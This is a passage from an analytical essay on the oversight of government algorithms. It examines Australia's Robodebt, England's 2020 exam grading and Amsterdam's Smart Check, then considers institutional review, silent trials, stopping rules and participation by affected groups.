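A reviewer with enough time can reduce some of these problems, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did when their tool displayed wrong scores. She can do much less when the software works as designed but the design is wrong.

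### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of supposedly overpaid welfare benefits. These benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on officials involved in the scheme, the Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax records and divided it evenly among the fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, they had to show that their reported income was correct or repay the difference in benefits.

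Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half, and reports all of this correctly. The software averages her annual pay of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight, so it flags A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. Michigan's MiDAS made a similar mistake.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission that investigated the scheme as finding "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". But a reviewer who only checked the calculations would have confirmed the unlawful debts. In the student's case, the annual total and the division were both correct. To reach a lawful result, the reviewer would have had to ignore the average and find out what the student earned in each fortnight. If the department had let every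 reviewer do that, it would no longer have been running the scheme it designed.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, found the problem before the scheme was approved. It asked for legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Australian law journal LSJ. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the scheme as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal.

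The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, but used the pause to improve recipients' experience of it and left the averaging in place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that April that the scheme followed the law. The commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

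*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. The government collected about A$751 million of this. It kept the scheme even though a tribunal had rejected averaging in numerous individual cases. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the software kept producing the same kind of debt for everyone else. The settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, some of which can go to people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone the scheme had pursued.

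Many recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern the period before a system launches. The commission recommended that proposals to ministers state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question. It also recommended that agencies have a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues.

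### England's 2020 exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers instead predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in every subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm that adjusted the grades to fit each school's past results.

Suppose no pupil at a school has got above a B in chemistry for years, and this year's top pupil deserves an A. The algorithm would probably give her a B because that is what the school's best pupils get. A reviewer might see from her work that this is unfair, but the grade follows correctly from her rank and the school's record. Raising it would put the school's grades out of line with its past results, which the algorithm was meant to match. Doing the same for every strong pupil at a weak school would amount to abandoning the algorithm.

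According to the EDPS, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected. Teachers tend to predict generously, so any correction would have lowered many grades, and the first figure does not show that 40 per cent of students got the wrong grade. The effect on disadvantaged students is stronger evidence against the design, because the design held individual students to their school's record.

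Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. These experts may well have had the knowledge to find the flaw, but they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

The government dropped the algorithm's grades four days after publishing the A-level results and let pupils have their teachers' grades where those were higher. By then some pupils had lost university places.

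### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam took much more care with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed further investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began designing it in 2019, partly because more than half of its investigations of applicants found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

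The model gave each applicant a score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It also chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow.

Choosing what to predict was harder. The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned which applications caseworkers had considered worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted this label was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data will probably flag too many ordinary applicants unless someone raises the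 threshold.

The city also had to define fairness. These are the results of its first model, as Lighthouse Reports calculated them.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

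The first three measures suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, while the last suggests that it treated Dutch applicants worse. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, improving one measure tends to worsen another. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable value judgement, but a reviewer looking at one file cannot revisit it because these measures all describe groups.

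To close the gap, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those of applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those of Western applicants. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

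### What the pilot found

The city tested the first model without consequences for anyone. The model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts then re-examined those it had flagged. This test revealed the bias that the designers later corrected. In 2023 the city ran a live pilot of the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications.

| | First model, test without consequences | Corrected model, live pilot |
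|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Gender | Men 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and according to the Pulitzer Center it was no better at choosing them. The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which would have left the city without a direct comparison. According to all three accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

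The pilot was probably too small to settle that question. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. A gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one pilot in six. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have produced roughly that many in total.

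According to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry for Smart Check, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. These employees could correct individual flags, but the shift in who was flagged only became visible when somebody counted the results by group.

In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. It then went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Stopping the pilot protected people from a new source of error but did not address the caseworkers' bias, and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised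 report on that bias.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green argues that laws should concentrate on choices like these instead of on the person who reviews each case. His argument runs as follows.

1. People cannot reliably do the oversight that policies ask of them.
2. Policies that allow an algorithm as long as someone oversees it therefore make faulty systems look acceptable, and shift the blame for their errors to the overseer.
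3. Before using an algorithm, an agency should therefore have to justify it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.
4. Agencies often ignore public concerns when the public has no power over them, so the public or an elected body should approve the plan.

The first premise applies to more than rubber-stamping. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by software, and others rely on a person's discretion or call for "meaningful" oversight. He cites evidence that people with real discretion often use it badly. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

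For the second premise, Green discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that changes no sentences can't improve sentencing and is therefore useless.

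He also describes how a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators did make mistakes, but the chief and the companies that built the system had far more control over whether anyone relied on it. Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not fix a system whose purpose is unjust, and that their success would make it harder to argue against using it.

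The justification in the third step starts with uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. Green thinks governments should ban these. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with software if research shows a benefit | Only people |
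| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people, with software if research shows a benefit |

Smart Check ended up in the top right-hand cell because judging which applications deserved investigation took discretion and the pilot had damaged confidence in the model. A year earlier, internal tests had shown the model to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, which would have put it in the cell below. The table's advice is sensible, but an agency may need a live trial to find out which cell applies.

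Green also wants agencies to test how people and the algorithm perform together, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. When he wrote, no policy required such tests before an algorithm was deployed.

### The last chance to intervene

The EDPS accepts that people can oversee a system before launch, but puts more weight on real-time oversight because it is the last chance to prevent harm. This argument is convincing for errors that differ from case to case. No city council could have foreseen that one applicant's employer would submit the wrong payslip, but a reviewer who telephones the applicant can find out. The argument is much weaker when the same error affects everyone. If reviewers had cancelled one Robodebt in five, about 346,000 people would still have received an unlawful demand, whereas no one would have received one if ministers had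 seen the 2014 legal advice and rejected the scheme.

Green's first premise is also too broad, given how well social workers used a score in the randomised child-protection trial. He could accept this, since he asks agencies for this kind of evidence. But the trial's evidence came from using the score with real families, and his plan calls for experimental evidence before launch. Few people would have predicted those results from laboratory experiments. A public body could more realistically approve a limited trial first and decide on wider use when it has the results.

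Institutions also fail, which is a harder problem for Green. A cabinet committee approved Robodebt and the Ombudsman found it lawful, both without accurate information. Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check before the pilot. Public review partly addresses this problem because it does not rely on one official to pass on the facts. If the government had published the 2014 advice, welfare lawyers would probably have challenged averaging before the first demands went out.

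Rejecting an algorithm can also preserve a bad human process, as it did in Amsterdam. Green replies that agencies have other ways to improve. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A false positive from such a system would usually mean that someone received an unnecessary letter.

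### Assessments before launch

Written assessments are the most common tool for early control. Canadian departments complete a questionnaire at the start of design, when they can still change what the system predicts. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires an assessment later, before the first use of a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

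These deployers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them and how people will oversee it. They must also set out what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national authority of the results, and update the assessment when circumstances change.

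Article 27 requires something like Green's justification but without his public vote, since a deployer does not need the authority's approval. The deployer must describe human oversight but does not have to show that it works. The assessment also takes place after the provider has chosen the prediction target and the training data. A welfare office that discovers a bad target at this stage can still refuse to use the system, but it may already have signed the contract.

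Article 27 does not apply yet, so nobody can measure its effect, but Amsterdam's experience is a reason to expect only modest results. According to the Algorithm Register, the city assessed Smart Check's effects on data protection and human rights, wrote instructions to prevent automation bias, and trained its staff. Some of this work probably improved the model, but the city still went ahead with Smart Check and stopped only when it had data from real applications. The register entry still lists better accuracy and more equal treatment among the model's advantages, although it gives the model's status as "out of use".

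### Silent trials and stopping rules

In a silent trial, software scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores, as in the first test of Smart Check. The welfare office could score its applications for three months while paying everyone as before, then have experts examine the cases the software would have flagged. At the rates in the earlier example, the first month would show the software flagging honest applicants in Northside about twelve times as often as those elsewhere, before anyone in Northside had lost a payment because of it.

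A silent trial cannot show how reviewers will respond to the scores, and it finds missed fraud only if the office also examines unflagged files. A good result also does not guarantee that the system will behave the same way later. In Amsterdam, the silent trial exposed the first model's bias, but when the corrected model went into a live pilot, the bias appeared to reverse. A second silent trial on new applications might have shown this without subjecting anyone to a needless investigation.

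A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will end a system's use and who has the authority to end it. The welfare office might decide to halt all suspensions if the software flags honest applicants in any district more than three times as often as in the rest of the city. Without such a rule, officials decide whether to stop after they have spent money and made promises. Robodebt's managers paused it for months without having to answer the central question of whether averaging was legal.

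The limit in the rule has to be realistic. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check ended because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No trial can provide that certainty, so requiring it would rule out any model, as well as the caseworkers. A better condition would set the largest gap between groups that the city will tolerate, and how confident the city must be that the real gap is smaller.

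Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If the office tests for a gap every month, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of finding one that does not exist, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The office can require stronger evidence at each check, but it will then take longer to notice a real problem. A temporary halt may be better than a permanent one in doubtful cases, since the office can keep paying people while it investigates.

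### Who speaks for the people affected

In autumn 2021, city employees first presented Smart Check to Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others that advised the city. After three meetings, the council concluded in March 2022 that the city should end the project.

It gave three main reasons. It thought that using variables such as year of birth was discriminatory. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control when the city applied algorithms to residents' data. Finally, it thought that processing so much personal data was "disproportionate" when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

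The designers removed age and some other variables, then continued. Openresearch.amsterdam says that participation played a crucial role in the development, which is fair about the choice of variables. But the council had asked the city to stop, and the city stopped only 20 months later, after the live pilot. The council's prediction of bias turned out to be reasonable, though removing the variables it had named did not prevent the bias.

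The city had been working on Smart Check for about two years before it asked the council for its views, so the council could comment on a fraud model but had no say in whether fraud was the right problem to work on. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the cost of living, the paperwork recipients face and officials' distrust of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommends consulting advocacy bodies before changing the social security system and consulting frontline staff while designing a programme, but does not propose giving either group a veto.

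A veto would have stopped Smart Check in 2022, sparing about 1,600 applicants the pilot. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved the project, because its members feared another scandal. If he was right, a council with a veto would have blocked the project whatever further evidence showed. The council's fifteen members also cannot speak for all of the city's roughly 35,000 recipients, some of whom might prefer a well-tested model to a biased caseworker. Still, recipients suffer most of the harm from a wrong flag, and the city can easily ignore a group that only gives advice. As a compromise, a refusal by the affected group could force a public vote in the elected city council.

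Amsterdam's elected councillors did not get such a vote before the pilot. They learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. Departments must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and councillors discuss it at a public meeting before voting. Green recommends this procedure as a model for algorithms, but gives no evidence of how often councillors refuse approval.

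The rules for choosing representatives also matter. Amsterdam has replaced the Participation Council with a smaller advisory council on welfare. The municipality's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) allows the new council up to 12 members and reserves at least six seats for clients or representatives of client organisations. The city's executive appoints the members, usually from candidates proposed by a committee. The executive also chooses half of that committee (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). Former members of either council cannot be appointed, which brings in new people but excludes those who learned how to question Smart Check.

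People also have to know that a system exists before they can object to it. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that in October 2025, only four of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed doing so. The following month, Australia made a new tool mandatory for deciding how much support older people receive. Human assessors collect the information but cannot override the result. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the responsible department had received 834 requests for internal review and that the Senate has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool. The government is also preparing general rules for automated decisions, but as of November 2026 it had not announced a date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.
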